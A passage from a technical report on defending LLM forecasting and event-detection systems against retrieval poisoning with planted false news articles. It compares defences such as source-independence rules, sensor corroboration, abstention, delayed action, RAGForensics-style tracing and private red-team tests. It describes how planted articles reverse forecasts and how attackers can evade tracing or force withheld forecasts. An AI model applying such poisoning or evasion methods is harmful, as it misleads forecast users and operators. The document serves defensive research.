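| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| False, from two sources acting together | 62% | 61% |

The 9% figure is partly circular because the same software had found the groups of copies used in the test. Results for reworded copies avoid this problem but rest on only 20 original articles for each kind of rewriting. Phi4 lost few true claims, and those it accepted arrived about 0.1 days later on average. A second model, Llama 3.2, accepted ten percentage points fewer true claims, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept claims that were true.

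Requiring two separate origins, without judging the claim itself, worked badly. The rule accepted 99% of the lies from two sources acting together. It accepted only half of the true claims, because the researchers assumed that half of all true claims have a single origin. In an earlier simulation, the rule accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth had one origin, and 22% when four-fifths did. A large share of true claims is likely to have a single origin in the first minutes after an event, so this rule would miss most early warnings.

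Zhang and Stadie suggest that grouping copies would also help partitioned retrieval, but they have not measured how much genuine news a forecaster would lose.

### Confirmation from a different kind of sensor

A forger who can publish articles usually cannot make a heat sensor record a fire. Lu and Zhang recommend corroborating inputs with sources of independent origin, but this is only a proposal in their work. Designers can use Bayes' rule to estimate roughly how much corroboration could add.

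In the earlier example, an explosion has a prior probability of 1% and a forger plants a false news report in 20% of the cases that would otherwise have none, so one report raises the probability to only 2.5%. Suppose a ground sensor also detects 60% of explosions and gives a false alarm in 1% of other cases. These figures are invented. A detection has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.01 = 60, so it raises the probability from 2.5% to about 60%, far more than another news report would.

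A sensor's failure to detect an explosion is weaker evidence than a detection. Its likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.4, so it would lower a probability of 91% to about 80%. Requiring a detection before every alert would make the system miss 40% of real explosions, so it would do better to use the sensor's result to adjust the probability.

The sensor must also measure the thing claimed. A heat detection at Niamey airport could have confirmed a fire somewhere on the site without showing that the terminal was burning. Different kinds of evidence can share a weakness. One person could paste a warship into a picture and broadcast a matching AIS signal, and the suspected tampering in Paris affected a physical thermometer. Clouds, orbits or a supplier's restrictions may also leave no recent reading.

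### Withholding a forecast or widening its range

When the evidence conflicts, a system can decline to answer or report a wider range. Language models do not do this reliably on their own. Metales and colleagues let phi4 answer "Unsure" to false claims about invented people. It did so for 68% of the claims backed by one report, but for only 4% when there were three copies of the report.

A rule outside the model might work better. Lu and Zhang have proposed widening the uncertainty when forecasts disagree, but did not test this. In the example of eight forecasts, the system could report the range from the second lowest to the second highest and withhold its forecast if that range were wider than 0.4. With one forecast of 0.95, the range stays at 0.24 to 0.34. With two, it widens to 0.26 to 0.95, so the system would withhold its forecast before the median moved. However, if the false story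 reached all eight forecasts, they would agree and the range would be too narrow to trigger the rule.

This rule would also let an attacker make the system withhold its forecasts by placing false articles in only two parts. Real breaking news could have the same effect, because the first reports would change some forecasts before others. An operator would need to have a person investigate each withheld forecast, or an attack would look like a day with nothing to report.

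Zhang and Stadie also suggest a rule to discount any event that rests on one source. Had the AIA Forecaster's supervisor acted on every sourcing doubt it recorded, it would have helped in at most 29% of attacked runs. The rule would also discount true stories that only one outlet has reported.

Lu and Zhang also propose checking forecasts against market prices, as the company Cassi already does. Five false articles raised their forecast probability that China would unban Bitcoin from 0.15 to 0.85, while the market price was 0.01. This check works only if there is a market on the same question.

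### Waiting before a costly action

A system can issue an alert at once and still delay the response. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the alert is true
- L, the extra loss if the response to a real event comes late
- C, the cost of acting on a false alert
- q, the chance that the wait exposes a false alert

Acting immediately is better if:

p × L > (1 − p) × q × C

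If an alert has a 9% chance of being real and waiting would expose 80% of false alerts, acting immediately makes sense only if a late response would do more than about eight times as much harm as responding to a false alert. If the chance is 91%, acting immediately makes sense even if a late response would do only a tenth as much harm.

Past cases show how much the length of the wait matters. Dataminr warned its clients four minutes after the false Associated Press tweet, so a trading program that held its orders for five minutes could have avoided the hoax, but it would also have traded late on every true report. A five-minute hold would have been much worse for Toretter, because its earthquake emails usually arrived about five minutes before the official announcement. A wait must also last until the false input is corrected. Polymarket allowed two hours for challenges, but the Institute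 for the Study of War corrected its map only after the Myrnohrad bet had paid out.

It therefore makes sense to delay actions that are expensive and hard to reverse. A cheaper precaution can come first. Network Rail, for example, stopped the trains at Lancaster before inspecting the bridge. An event detector could similarly alert a duty officer within a minute but wait for confirmation before triggering an airport closure or a share sale. These are design proposals. The experiments with planted articles measured how forecasts changed, but not the losses that a delay would prevent or cause.

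### Tracing and removing a planted item

Some false inputs will get through, and an operator can find them later only if the system has kept records. A useful record of each forecast would include the queries, the passages retrieved and their order, the time of collection, and the separate forecasts behind the final figure. The operator could then remove one passage at a time and rerun the forecast to see which passage had changed the result.

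Zhang and colleagues automated a similar search with a system called RAGForensics. It starts when a user reports a wrong answer:

1. The system retrieves the five passages that best match the question.
2. A language model judges whether each passage pushes the reader towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. The system removes the passages that do and searches again.
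4. It stops when it has found five that do not.

Against three attacks on three datasets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the others. It also did well against two attacks designed to deceive it. However, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on RAGForensics, found in *Who Taught the Lie?* that RAGForensics failed when the attacker disguised the link between the planted text and the wrong answer. Their newer system, RAGOrigin, also scores how highly each text ranked and how much it influenced the answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a method that uses logs to find the characters within a passage that caused the wrong answer, and lets the operator decide whether to remove them.

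All this evidence comes from questions with a known wrong answer, such as who runs a company. A forecast of 0.8 may not look wrong until the event fails to happen, perhaps months later. The method could also flag genuine articles, because they can support a forecast that turns out to be wrong, so someone still has to check whether the reported event was invented.

Deleting a false article may leave its claim in summaries, event records and other forecasts. The system's records therefore need to link each item to everything derived from it, so that an operator can recalculate those outputs and warn the people who received them.

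### Testing with planted items

Operators can measure their own exposure by adding false articles to a private copy of their archive, so that nothing reaches the public or another company's crawler. The test could follow the design used by Zhang and Stadie, who fixed the questions, the attacker's direction and the measurements in advance. They compared the attacks with clean runs, repeats of those runs and runs with a genuine new article.

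A test needs genuine news for comparison, because a filter that discarded every surprising story would score perfectly against planted items. Alongside the reversal rate, the test should report how much genuine news the defence discards and how many warnings the system misses. It should also include planted items adapted to the defence, because both the filter and the partitions looked strong against only one invented article.

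The planted items need checking too. Zhang and Stadie searched the web for any real report of each invented event, and one of them read every article they accepted. For the later prediction-market questions, 188 of 230 drafts passed. They afterward found errors in four approved articles, such as an official who had left office. Excluding these four changed the main results by less than a percentage point.

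Such tests are cheap. One run of the rebuilt AIA Forecaster cost about $0.26, so running 300 questions with and without a false article would cost about $156. Using more questions also makes small changes easier to detect. A measured reversal rate of 10% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points with 42 independent forecasts, but about three with 300.
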